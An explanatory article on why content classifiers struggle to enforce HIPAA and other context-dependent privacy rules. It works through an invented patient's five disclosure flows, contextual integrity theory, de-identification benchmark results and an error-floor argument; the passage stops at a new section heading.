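# Can content classifiers enforce privacy law that depends on context?

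## Privacy as appropriate flow, and what a filter sees

Many privacy laws permit or forbid a disclosure depending on who makes it, who receives it, for what purpose and on what conditions. The main US federal law of this kind for medical information is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Under such a law, it can be legal to send a text to one reader but not to another. This makes the law hard to enforce with a content classifier, a program that labels or blocks text based only on the text itself. A detector of names and identity numbers is a simple example.

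The clinic that ordered a blood test for Ana Rivera, an invented patient, has the sentence "Ana Rivera's blood test of 3 March shows diabetes" in her record. The clinic could send it to the specialist who is treating her, to Ana herself, to her health insurer in support of a claim, to her employer without her authorisation, or to her employer with her signed authorisation. Each of these is an information flow, meaning one transfer of information about a subject from a sender to a recipient. The wording is the same in all five, but HIPAA generally permits four and forbids the unauthorised disclosure to her employer.

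### What HIPAA permits

The detailed rules are in the Privacy Rule, a regulation that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first issued in December 2000. It binds "covered entities", which are health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data from one format to another) and providers who send health information electronically in standard transactions such as insurance claims. It also applies to their business associates, the contractors who handle patient data on their behalf.

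The Rule covers protected health information, which HHS summarises as information in any form, including speech, that relates to a person's health, care or payment for care and that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to identify them. Ana's sentence contains her name and diagnosis, but whether the Rule covers it still depends partly on where it is kept, because the definition excludes employment records that a covered entity holds as an employer. If Ana worked for the clinic and handed in the same sentence to explain a week's sick leave, the Rule would cover the copy in her chart but not the one in her personnel file.

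Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a covered entity may not use or disclose protected health information "except as permitted or required". The Rule requires disclosure only to patients who ask for their own records and to HHS when it investigates compliance. It permits disclosure in many more cases: to the patient; for treatment, payment and "health care operations" (such as quality reviews, audits and training); when the patient has had a chance to object; and for 12 public-interest purposes, such as disease reporting, court proceedings and research. For nearly everything else, the covered entity needs the patient's written authorisation.

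For the most part, the Rule does not grade information by sensitivity. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) that the requirements are generally the same for all protected health information, including genetic information, with psychotherapy notes as an exception. A filter that ranked medical facts by sensitivity would therefore be of little use under HIPAA, because whether a disclosure is allowed depends mostly on the parties and the purpose.

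Answering those questions decides Ana's five cases. The clinic may write to the specialist because a covered entity may disclose information for a health care provider's treatment activities, and "treatment" includes consultations and referrals. It may send Ana her own result, and must do so if she asks. It may also send the result to the insurer for the insurer's payment activities, but it must make reasonable efforts to send no more than that purpose requires. This "minimum necessary" standard does not apply to disclosures to the specialist for treatment or to Ana.

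By contrast, when an employer asks a provider directly for information about an employee, the provider cannot give it without the employee's authorisation unless other laws require it, according to HHS's *Employers and Health Information in the Workplace*. The Rule has narrow exceptions, such as for findings about work-related illness that an employer needs to comply with safety law, but a routine diabetes result does not fit them. The clinic may disclose the result if Ana signs a valid authorisation. The regulation *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020) requires the document to describe the information specifically, identify who may disclose it and to whom, state the purpose and an expiry date or event, carry a dated signature, and give notice of matters such as the right to revoke. The clinic cannot rely on an authorisation that has expired or that it knows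 Ana has revoked.

All of this holds only "generally", because HIPAA sets minimum protections that states can exceed. HHS's *Is this more protective state law preempted by the Privacy Rule?* gives the example of a state law that prohibits disclosing a patient's HIV status where the Privacy Rule would allow it, and explains that the state law remains in force. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Release or Disclosure of Health Records* (2025), a provider may not release a patient's records without a signed and dated consent, specific authorisation in Minnesota law, or an assurance from another provider that holds such a consent. Exceptions include medical emergencies and releases to providers within related health care entities for current treatment. If Ana's specialist works at an unrelated practice and no exception applies, the clinic needs her signed consent to release her records to either the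 specialist or the insurer, even though HIPAA does not require it for either release.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the flow of information in keeping with the norms of its social context. Theories that treat some facts as secret and others as public have trouble with Ana's sentence, which is neither. Nissenbaum introduced the idea in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to address surveillance in public places, where it was hard to explain under older theories what anyone had lost. The early version included norms of appropriateness, which determine what sort of information belongs in a setting, and norms of distribution, which govern its movement. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates appropriateness with medicine, where it is fitting to share details of one's physical condition but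 not one's salary.

The later version, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), is more exact. On this account, a practice preserves privacy when the flows it generates conform to the legitimate norms of the context, and violates privacy when they breach those norms. The definition doesn't favour withholding information. Ana gives up no privacy when her diabetes result reaches her specialist, because that is where the result ought to go. If privacy meant secrecy, every useful disclosure would reduce it, and patients would have to give up some privacy to be treated.

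A fully stated norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the information type and the transmission principle. The first three are identified by their roles. The specialist receives the information as someone treating Ana, and she would be a different kind of recipient if she were also Ana's landlady and asked for it in that capacity. The transmission principle is the condition under which the flow is allowed, such as consent, confidentiality or legal compulsion. It is the least familiar of the five, and Nissenbaum explains it with video cameras. A camera in a public place removes the condition of reciprocity, even if the place and the people are unchanged, because people can see the passers-by who look at them but cannot see who is watching them on film. Defenders of such cameras overlook this change when they argue that passers-by could see the same people anyway.

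In all five of Ana's flows, the sender is her clinic (acting as a health care provider), the subject is Ana (as a patient), and the information type is a test result with a diagnosis. The other two parameters vary.

| Recipient | Transmission principle | HIPAA's general answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treating specialist | In confidence, for treatment | Permitted |
| Ana | The subject's own entitlement | Permitted, and required if she asks |
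| Health insurer | In confidence, for payment | Permitted, within the minimum necessary |
| Employer | At the employer's request, without authorisation | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions |
| Employer | With Ana's valid written authorisation | Permitted, within its terms |

"For treatment" and "for payment" do not quite fit the middle column, because a purpose concerns what the recipient later does with the information, while a transmission principle applies to the transfer. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on putting the theory into formal logic, has urged a separate parameter for use because American privacy rules, including HIPAA, refer to use so often. Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded", with company takeovers in mind. A firm that buys another can acquire data that the two could not lawfully have exchanged while they were separate. The addition seems right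 for HIPAA, which refers to so many purposes, and an enforcer has to know the purpose however it is classified.

Research on public attitudes and on legal texts suggests that all five parameters need to be specified. Nissenbaum cites two large studies with Kirsten Martin, which gave members of the public short scenarios and varied the details systematically. People's judgements responded to all five parameters, and when a description left some out, different people interpreted it differently. A close analysis of the HIPAA rules and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial information, also found the five parameters in the legal text. The theory's own developers contributed to both lines of work, so the evidence is not fully independent. Still, the result about incomplete descriptions is plausible for Ana's sentence, because most people would want to know who would receive it before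 judging whether it is all right to send. Nissenbaum does allow some parameters to be left unstated in a closed setting. A hospital's access system can usually assume that the subject is a patient, and a filter on one clinic's outgoing mail can take the sender as given.

### Social norms and legal norms

Contextual integrity is a theory of social norms, which in Nissenbaum's words "may or may not be enshrined in law". These norms and the law often agree in medicine. When they differ, a flow of information can comply with one and violate the other.

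Suppose Ana signs the authorisation because her employer has made the job depend on it. HHS (2002) advised that nothing in the HIPAA Privacy Rule prohibits an employer from making employment conditional on an authorisation, though other laws may. Many people would still find the disclosure objectionable. Nissenbaum counts keeping patient information from prospective employers among the entrenched norms of health care, and lists "coerced" as a separate transmission principle from consent. The argument for the norm concerns health as well as Ana's embarrassment and prospects at work, because patients who fear where their information will end up may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's.

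The opposite mismatch also occurs. A Minnesota doctor who calls an unrelated specialist about Ana without signed consent or an applicable exception breaks the statute, even though many patients would expect a conscientious doctor to make that call. And if Ana tells a friend about the diabetes and the friend tells the whole office, the friend has betrayed a confidence, but HIPAA doesn't apply because the friend is not a covered entity or a business associate.

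Anyone building a filter must therefore decide which set of norms it should enforce. A filter tuned to what people find creepy would block some lawful disclosures and allow some unlawful ones, even if it worked perfectly. For enforcing the law, contextual integrity is most useful as a list of facts to collect, and the law determines what follows from them.

European law depends on similar facts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation, for any processing of personal data. Its purpose limitation principle requires later uses to be compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected.

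### Three questions about a filter

A content classifier receives only the text. From Ana's sentence it can extract a name, a date, a test and a diagnosis, which is most of what it needs to identify the subject and the information type. Those two parameters are the same in all five flows. The recipient and the transmission principle vary, but the sentence contains neither, so the classifier gives it the same label whether it is going to the specialist or to the employer.

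It helps to break "does the filter work?" into three separate questions.

A filter can fail to recognise the information before any legal question arises. A doctor would learn much the same thing from "A.R.'s A1c came back at 8.2" as from the original sentence, but the reworded version contains no full name and doesn't mention diabetes.

To judge whether a message is legal, a filter needs context facts, which may not appear in the text: roles, relationships, purpose, consent and past events. For example, the text may not show that the recipient is Ana's specialist, or that Ana revoked her authorisation last Tuesday. Longer messages often contain hints, such as a salutation or a line stating that the patient has consented, but a sender can write that line even if the patient has not.

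A filter that has all the facts can still give the wrong answer if it doesn't know the governing norm, because the law differs between places, as Minnesota shows, and changes over time. HHS's summary of the Privacy Rule still lists certain laboratory results among the exceptions to a patient's right of access, but Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* records that this exception ended in October 2014. A program that took its rules from the summary could wrongly refuse Ana her own blood test. In 2024 HHS issued a rule that required some people seeking information related to reproductive health care to attest that they did not want it for a prohibited purpose, and that rule has since been vacated. In the latest change, in November 2026, HHS set a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, and the new rule also deals with disclosures to social services, as *HHS Issues Final HIPAA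 Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports. The old limit was 30 days, and the compliance date is 19 July 2027, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026). A clinic that sends Ana her result on the twentieth day is on time today but will generally be late after that date, even if the result is word for word the same.

A content classifier addresses only the first question, but the lawfulness of Ana's five flows depends on the other two. How much of a law like HIPAA can a classifier enforce on its own? Where it falls short, can records, a written policy, a language model told the circumstances, or a person reliably supply the context facts and the norm?

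## What content classifiers detect, and the legal rules they can apply

The simplest content classifier is a pattern matcher, a set of hand-written rules for finding strings with a known shape. A US Social Security number has nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four, so one short rule catches most of them. Credit card numbers include a check digit, which lets a program discard many strings that only look like card numbers. These rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they work poorly on names, which have no fixed shape.

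Two measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of the real identifiers that it finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. A third figure, F1, combines them and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, ran pattern rules alone on a set of intensive-care nursing notes and measured 87.1% precision but only 25.7% recall. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, measured 57.4% recall for patterns on notes from a children's cancer service. The higher recall may be partly because 72% of the identifiers in those notes were dates, which have fairly regular formats.

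A token classifier is a model that labels every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Because it learns from labelled examples, it can use the rest of a sentence to tell the month of May from a patient called May.

A guard model takes a whole message and returns a verdict, such as "allow" or "block". In some designs, the policy is fixed during training. In others, the operator writes the policy in ordinary language and supplies it with each message, so the operator can change the policy by editing the text.

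In *MEDPRIV-BENCH*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a narrow classifier of this general type to check language models' answers to medical questions. They took patient summaries from published case reports, added invented sensitive facts, such as that the patient lives in a car, and kept a list of these facts. The classifier takes an answer and one fact from the list, and decides whether the fact follows from the answer. If any fact does, the whole answer counts as a leak. Measured against human annotators, the classifier caught 90.7% of leaks, with an F1 of 75.3%. Those figures imply a precision of about 64%, so roughly one in three of the leaks it flagged was false. It also needs the list of facts in advance, which the researchers had because they invented the facts.

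A guard model that receives only the message cannot apply a written rule such as "do not send diagnoses to employers", because the message may not show that the recipient is an employer. If the operator adds the recipient and the purpose to the input, the program stops being a content classifier and becomes an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a described flow of information is permitted.

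### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a token classifier for personal information, in April 2026. Anyone can download it and run it on a laptop, so a clinic could filter its text without sending it to another company. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) lists eight categories: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and "secrets" such as passwords. The list has no category for illnesses or test results.

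The model began as a text generator. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that scores privacy labels, and trained the model on labelled text. It also let the model use the words on both sides of a token instead of only the earlier ones. Within each layer, a token can draw on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it, a window of 257 including itself. The model can process documents of up to 128,000 tokens in one go, but each layer connects a token only to others in its window. Some information can travel further by passing through the model's eight layers.

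Most identifiers are longer than one token, so the labels have to mark where each identifier begins and ends. Each of the eight categories therefore has four labels, for a token that begins an identifier, continues it, ends it or is the whole of it. A "background" label for all other tokens makes 33 labels in total. If each word of Ana Rivera's sentence were one token, "Ana" would get the label for the beginning of a person's name, "Rivera" the label for its end, and "diabetes" the background label.

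For each token, the model produces 33 scores, one for each possible label. Privacy Filter then uses constrained Viterbi decoding, a standard method for finding the best complete sequence of labels. It adds up the scores of the individual labels and further terms for the step from each label to the next, rules out invalid steps, and picks the sequence with the highest total. A token may therefore get a label other than its highest-scoring one. Taking the highest score for each token separately could give an impossible result, such as the middle of a phone number that never began.

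Users can also adjust the terms for these steps to trade precision against recall. Penalizing steps that stay in the background and favoring steps that start or continue an identifier produces more and longer redactions, which catch more identifiers but also remove more harmless text. A hospital releasing notes to outsiders might accept that loss, while a team that needs readable notes might adjust the terms the other way. Changing these terms doesn't require retraining the model, but adding a category or redefining an existing one does.

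For Ana's sentence, a good result would be "[person]'s blood test of [date] shows diabetes", though whether the date should be masked is debatable. The date category is for dates that identify a private person, yet in the sample email in OpenAI's announcement, the model masks a product's launch date.

OpenAI tested the model on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark for detecting personally identifiable information (PII) in six languages. Token-level precision was 94.0%, recall 98.0% and F1 96.0%. Staff found that many of the errors were faults in the benchmark, such as a name that the model had marked but the benchmark's labels had left out. OpenAI then used a larger model, GPT-5.4, to review every detection that had no matching label. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as real personal information, and human reviewers checked 100 of these and agreed with all of them. No longer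 counting these detections as errors raised precision to 96.8% and F1 to 97.4%, and barely changed recall.

The correction seems reasonable, but the corrected recall may still be too high. The correction started from Privacy Filter's own detections, so it could not find identifiers that both the model and the labels had missed.

Results on other text are much lower. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 benchmarks without retraining it. F1 was 0.855 on one set of synthetic personal data and 0.464 on synthetic medical consultations, where recall was 82% but precision only 32%. The medical text comes from the SPY dataset. On SPY's medical and legal questions together, OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.545 before further training and 0.962 after training on a tenth of the examples. Much of the original gap came from different definitions, since SPY counts only the details of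 the person asking the question, not those of other people mentioned.

### What "context-aware" means

OpenAI calls Privacy Filter "context-aware", and in its own tests the context was wording near an identifier. Some examples put a clue directly before the identifier, as in "This is my home landline number" followed by the number. Others put the clue after it or left it out. Recall across all categories was 86.3% with the clue before the identifier, 70.5% with the clue after it and 58.4% with no clue. For phone numbers, recall fell from 91.9% to 31.8% without the clue.

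Context here means the surrounding words, and they have to be fairly close. In another test, a speaker says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and gives the number much later, next to that word. The model found fewer of these numbers as the distance between the explanation and the number grew.

Privacy Filter is also meant to separate private details from public ones, so it might mask a patient's address but leave a company's head office alone. This is closer to a legal distinction, but it still concerns the information and not the flow. The model takes in text and labels stretches of it. It has no separate input for the recipient or the purpose, and no label that means "permitted". If the clinic typed "for Dr Osei, who is treating Ana Rivera" at the top of the message, the text would contain two more names for the model to mask.

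In its model card, OpenAI warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity or compliance, or as "a legal determination system", and recommends human review for sensitive work such as medicine. It describes the filter as a component that finds candidates. The surrounding system then masks them, raises an alert or passes them to a person.

The card also reports that the model's recall was 67% when digits were written as words and 63% when odd spaces broke up an identifier. People do write phone numbers in these ways, sometimes to get them past a filter.

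### Safe Harbor, a legal rule about text

HIPAA's treatment of de-identified information suits content classifiers far better. Information that no longer identifies anyone is not protected health information, so once a clinic has properly de-identified a record, the Privacy Rule does not limit who may receive it or why, though other laws may. The contextual facts that decide Ana's five cases then no longer matter under HIPAA.

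The Rule offers two ways to get there, and one of them, Safe Harbor, is mainly a list of things to delete. It appears in section 164.514(b)(2) of the federal regulations, which eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* reproduces in its current form. The clinic must remove 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

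- names;
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people;
- all parts of dates except the year, and all ages over 89;
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
- web addresses and IP addresses;
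- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

In Ana's sentence, her name and "3 March" must be removed. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) confirms that the rule covers the date of a laboratory test, and that initials can't be used in place of a name. The remaining text is "blood test shows diabetes", perhaps with the year.

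A program can apply most of this list using the text and a few reference tables. The ZIP code exception, for example, requires only current census figures. In some hard cases, the list doesn't require the clinic to remove anything. HHS gives the example of a note that mentions "Newark, NJ" without indicating whether it refers to the patient's home, an earlier doctor's office or the scene of a car accident. The clinic may leave the words in. It may also keep the names of doctors and nurses, unless they would help to identify the patient.

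The last item on the list is hard for software to detect because no pattern covers every characteristic that might be unique. A job title usually doesn't identify anyone, but "current President of State University" identifies one person. Deciding whether a characteristic is unique takes knowledge from outside the note.

### How much the software finds

Burkin scored five existing tools and several new combinations on two collections of notes from one Boston hospital, with the original identifiers replaced by realistic fakes. The most thorough combination runs pattern rules, a clinical token classifier and a language model on a computer inside the hospital. It removes whatever any of them detects, and returns nothing if one of them fails. Palacios and colleagues tested language models, using a prompt based on the Safe Harbor list, on 100 real notes from Texas Children's Hospital in which trained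 annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) used 3,650 radiology and pathology records from a British hospital group, which clinicians had marked using a list of identifiers adapted from HIPAA's.

| Notes | Software | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes (Burkin) | Privacy Filter, default settings | 32.9% | 59.2% |
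| | Stanford/Penn clinical token classifier | 96.1% | 63.6% |
| | Burkin's most thorough combination | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| Discharge summaries (Burkin) | Privacy Filter, default settings | 28.8% | 96.4% |
| | Stanford/Penn clinical token classifier | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| | Burkin's most thorough combination | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Children's cancer notes (Palacios and colleagues) | OpenMed token classifier | 80.1% | 69.4% |
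| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the written prompt | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| British records (Kuo and colleagues) | Microsoft's Azure de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Burkin counts an identifier as found if the software marks any part of it, while Palacios and colleagues count partial masking as a miss. Still, the best systems find about 95% to 99% of identifiers, and Privacy Filter finds about a third with its default settings. This is probably partly because its categories don't match the legal list. For example, it is designed to detect only dates that identify someone, while Safe Harbor covers every date directly related to the patient.

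A recall of 95% can still leave identifiers in many notes, because one note can contain dozens. Burkin's combination missed 1,371 identifiers in 494 discharge summaries, or nearly three per summary on average. Almost all of these were invented names that Burkin had inserted into gaps of unknown content, so real summaries could be easier. In the nursing notes, which are much shorter, it missed 10 identifiers in 1,307 notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about two per note in Texas. Safe Harbor does not allow for a small error rate. It requires that the identifiers "are removed", and HHS applies this to free text as well as to database fields, provided that the identifier is recognisable as one.

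But some of the misses may not matter legally. Kuo and colleagues found that 6,870 of the 6,901 names in the British records belonged to health care staff and only 31 to patients. A tool could miss every patient's name in that collection and still have recall above 99% for names. A hospital that wants to know how often patients' names get through would have to measure that separately.

The misses in Texas show how much the result depends on the information the software is given. Of the 211 identifiers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed in one run, 61 were local terms, such as the abbreviation "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. When Palacios and colleagues added these kinds of identifier to the prompt, local misses fell from 61 to 13. Precision also fell, from 88.1% to 80.7%, and adding examples of text to leave alone raised it to 82.9%. They wrote the additions after studying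 errors in the same notes, so the gain at another hospital could be smaller. The result still favours classifiers with a written policy, because the hospital could correct the prompt in an afternoon without retraining anything.

The same study found errors in its own labels. The models had flagged 414 apparent identifiers that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them found that all were genuine. The researchers then relabelled the ten notes with the most discrepancies. On those notes, the original prompt's recall fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, because the new labels included many local identifiers that it had left in place. OpenAI's correction had raised Privacy Filter's score because it removed disputed detections from the count. Palacios and colleagues instead marked each newly confirmed term wherever it occurred, which revealed more misses. Published recall figures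 for de-identification may well be too high when nobody has audited the labels in this way.

People overlook things too. In the British study, two clinicians who marked the same records agreed with an F1 of 0.977, and every disagreement came from one of them missing a word. The best software reached 0.939 against the clinicians' labels, and it isn't affected by fatigue. For removing listed identifiers from large numbers of notes, a good classifier with local adjustments and spot checks is a sensible choice, partly because the alternative in practice is often to release nothing.

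### What the list leaves over

Safe Harbor requires the clinic to delete all 18 kinds of identifier and to have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information, alone or combined with other information, to identify the patient. HHS interprets "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. Reading studies about re-identification doesn't by itself give a clinic actual knowledge, and the clinic need not assume that every recipient is a skilled investigator.

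The condition still depends on context, however. Two of HHS's four examples concern the patient's own details (having been a university president, and a multiple birth so unusual that newspapers reported it). The other two depend on the recipient. In one, the clinic knows that the researcher receiving the data has a relative among the patients and would recognise the case from the operations described. In the other, someone has told the clinic that the recipient has a table for identifying the patients. In either case, the clinic might lawfully send the same text to somebody else.

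For a simpler example, suppose Ana's employer writes to the clinic to ask about her health, and the clinic replies with only the cleaned sentence, "blood test shows diabetes". A content classifier would find no identifiers in the reply, but the employer and the clinic would both know it was about Ana.

Combinations of ordinary details can also identify people. Guan and colleagues describe an answer that mentions untreated depression, life in a car without a refrigerator for injections, and a refusal to involve the family. It contains no name or number, but a social worker in a small town might recognise the patient. Palacios and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Latanya Sweeney used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in Washington State hospital discharge data. The data contained no names or addresses, but it included the hospital and the attending doctor,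 so the result does not measure the risk that remains after a thorough Safe Harbor clean-up.

The list does greatly reduce that risk. HHS cites estimates that the combination of full birth date, gender and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. Safe Harbor cuts the birth date to the year and the ZIP code to its first three digits, which lowers the figure to about 0.04%.

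The alternative is Expert Determination, in section 164.514(b)(1). Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small". The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify people from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and may reach different conclusions about the same dataset in different settings. For instance, HHS notes that North Carolina's voter register was free while Wisconsin's cost more than $15,000, so it was cheaper to put names to records in North Carolina. Some experts put an expiry date on their conclusions because new data sources keep appearing.

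Safe Harbor is mostly a rule whose content is fixed in advance, while Expert Determination is a standard that a person has to apply to the case. A classifier can still do much of the de-identification work under Expert Determination, but it cannot make the determination itself. The expert can include the classifier's measured error rate in the estimate of risk, which Safe Harbor's list does not provide for, and can require further safeguards, such as a contract that forbids re-identification.

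HIPAA also has an intermediate option, the limited data set. The clinic removes 16 direct identifiers, including names and phone numbers, but may keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes, which researchers often need. A classifier can remove the identifiers in much the same way as for Safe Harbor. But the result is still protected health information, and HIPAA allows the clinic to share it only for research, public health or health care operations, and only under a signed agreement about its use. The classifier has no information about the purpose or the agreement.

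De-identification is useful when the recipient doesn't need to know who the patient is, as in most research and teaching. Ana's specialist does need to know, and her insurer can't pay a claim for an anonymous blood test. The clinic has to leave her name in these messages, and HIPAA's ordinary conditions on who may receive them, and why, still apply.

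## Why the same text can be lawful in one flow and unlawful in another

A clinic that has to leave Ana Rivera's name in a message can still run the message through a content classifier, which will block it or let it through. Engineers can reduce the mistakes that come from weak software. Other mistakes will occur because the classifier lacks facts about the context, such as who the recipient is, and these set a minimum error rate that better software can't remove.

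### The error floor

Let c be the complete text of a message, including any greeting and signature, and let η(c) be the probability that a flow with that text is unlawful. If a clinic sends the same text ten times and three of those flows are unlawful, η(c) is 0.3.

A content classifier has to treat the ten flows alike, because it receives the same input each time. If it allows them all, it makes three mistakes, and if it blocks them all, it makes seven. Its best possible error rate for this text is therefore 0.3, the smaller of η(c) and 1 − η(c). Blocking at random doesn't help. A classifier that blocks the text with probability q has an expected error rate of

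q × (1 − η(c)) + (1 − q) × η(c)

This is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.3, so it cannot be lower than 0.3.

Other texts have other values of η. Averaging over everything the clinic sends, with each text counted as often as it occurs, gives the lowest error rate that any content classifier can reach:

E[min(η(c), 1 − η(c))]

Here E means the average and min means the smaller of the two values. Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error.

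Training cannot reduce the error rate below three in ten, because η(c) depends on whom the clinic writes to, its reasons for writing and the law, not on the classifier. A poorly trained classifier might estimate η(c) at 0.6 and block the text, which would be wrong seven times in ten. With more examples, its estimate would fall towards 0.3, and it would allow the text and be wrong three times in ten. Further examples would only confirm that estimate, because three in ten would be labelled "unlawful" and seven "lawful", with no difference in wording for a model of any size to learn.

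A context fact can lower the floor because it sorts flows with the same text into groups. If x is the recipient's role, the relevant probability becomes η(c, x), and the floor becomes E[min(η(c, x), 1 − η(c, x))]. This can't be higher than the old floor, since a program that receives x can ignore it. It is lower only if x changes the best decision for some flows, so for at least one text, η(c, x) must be above one half in some groups and below it in others. A fact that shifts the probability only slightly, such as the day of the week when clerks make slightly more mistakes on Fridays, would probably leave the floor unchanged.

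### A thousand identical messages

Suppose a clinic has sent the sentence "The blood test you asked about shows diabetes" 1,000 times, to specialists, patients, insurers and employers, and 100 of those flows were unlawful. A filter that uses only the text can do no better than allow all 1,000 and make 100 mistakes.

Of the 1,000 messages, 120 went to employers. Patients had authorised 40 of these, and the other 80 were unlawful. Of the 880 messages to other recipients, 20 were unlawful. A filter given the recipient's role should block all messages to employers and allow the rest. It then makes 60 mistakes, because it blocks the 40 authorised messages and allows 20 unlawful ones. If the filter is also given whether the patient has signed a valid authorisation, it can allow those 40, which reduces the mistakes to 20.

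Those last 20 depend on other facts. For instance, some of the messages might have gone to doctors who were not treating the patient, and a filter would need a record of who is treating whom to find them.

So far, each mistake has counted equally, but a clinic may regard a miss (an unlawful flow that gets through) as much worse than a false block (a lawful flow that the filter stops). If a miss is 20 times as bad, blocking a text has the lower expected harm whenever 20 × η(c) is greater than 1 − η(c), which happens when η(c) is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The diabetes sentence has an η of 10%. Allowing all 1,000 messages would produce 100 misses, which are as bad as 2,000 false blocks, while blocking them all would produce 900 false blocks. The best content classifier therefore blocks every message, including the 900 lawful ones, and no specialist, insurer or patient gets a result.

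The filter can avoid this by using the recipient's role. Only 20 of the 880 messages to other recipients, or about 2.3%, are unlawful. That is below the threshold, so the filter should let them through even when missing an unlawful message is weighted this heavily.

| What the filter knows | Fewest possible mistakes | Lowest possible cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 100 | 900 |
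| Text and authorisation | 100 | 860 |
| Text and recipient's role | 60 | 440 |
| Text, role and authorisation | 20 | 400 |

The second row assumes that the 40 authorised messages to employers are the only ones with an authorisation on file. Giving the filter information about authorisations but not recipients doesn't reduce its mistakes, because most lawful messages, such as those to specialists, don't need an authorisation under HIPAA. A missing authorisation means little unless the filter also has information showing that the recipient is an employer. Context facts can therefore be much more useful together than separately, and a clinic that adds them to its filter one at a time may wrongly conclude that one is useless.

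Treating all false blocks as equally harmful is also a simplification. A specialist who is about to prescribe a drug may need the result today, while an insurer can usually wait a week. The clinic could give more weight to false blocks of the specialist's copy, but the filter could only apply that weight if it could distinguish the specialist's copy from the insurer's.

Overall accuracy can hide all of this. If the 1,000 messages were part of a stream of 100,000, and the other 99,000 were lawful appointment reminders and supply orders, a filter that allowed everything would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every unlawful disclosure. A clinic choosing a filter should therefore ask for the rates of misses and false blocks on messages containing health information, where the same words can be lawful or unlawful.

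### When hints in the text are enough

The example is weakened by the fact that real messages are rarely identical. A letter to a specialist usually begins "Dear Dr Osei" and thanks him for seeing the patient, while a letter to an employer may mention sick leave or be addressed to "the HR manager". Most long letters occur only once, so η(c) must mean the probability that a flow is unlawful given everything a perfect reader could infer from its words. For many letters that probability might be close to 0 or 1, and then the floor would be close to zero.

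The formula allows for this, since c includes every hint in the text. The floor it gives is for a particular stream of messages and depends on how much they reveal about their circumstances. In the example, suppose that 108 of the 120 messages to employers open with "Dear HR manager", that no other messages do, and that the greeting is equally common in lawful and unlawful messages to employers, so that 72 of the 108 are unlawful. A filter that blocks those 108 wrongly blocks 36 lawful messages and misses 28 unlawful ones. Its total of 64 mistakes is only slightly more than the 60 it could achieve if it had the recipient's role from a reliable record.

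This kind of correlation is most dependable when one system produces both the text and the address. If laboratory software fills in the greeting and the fax number from the same entry in a patient's record, the greeting in effect copies the context fact, and the filter could just as well read the entry itself. Correlation can also be good enough when a mistake does little harm. For example, a program might react to "Dear HR manager" by asking the clerk whether there is a signed authorisation. A needless question takes the clerk only a few seconds, so a filter that is right nine times in ten could be well worth having.

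Using hints in the text works much less well for misdirected messages. If a clerk faxes Dr Osei's letter to Ana's employer by mistake, the letter still has the greeting and clinical detail of a lawful referral. A filter that has learned to rely on those features will let through the kind of disclosure it is meant to catch.

Senders can also change the hints the filter relies on. Suppose the senders of the 72 unlawful messages learn that "Dear HR manager" triggers the filter and drop the greeting, while the authorised senders keep it. The same filter now blocks 36 lawful messages and misses all 100 unlawful ones. That makes 136 mistakes, compared with 100 if it allowed everything. A hurried clerk may evade the filter without malice, by copying whatever wording got through last time.

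Hints in the text also don't carry over reliably from one organisation to another. An occupational health clinic, which examines workers for their employers, might send most of its letters to HR managers, with a signed authorisation on file. A greeting to an HR manager would then suggest a lawful flow, and a filter trained at Ana's clinic would block many of the occupational clinic's ordinary letters.

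A recent change, such as a revoked authorisation, may leave no trace in the text. Hints in the text are therefore a reasonable basis for warnings and for sorting messages, but a poor basis for final decisions when the unlawful cases are accidents, when senders have a reason to evade the filter, or when the deciding fact is recent.

### Names that several people share

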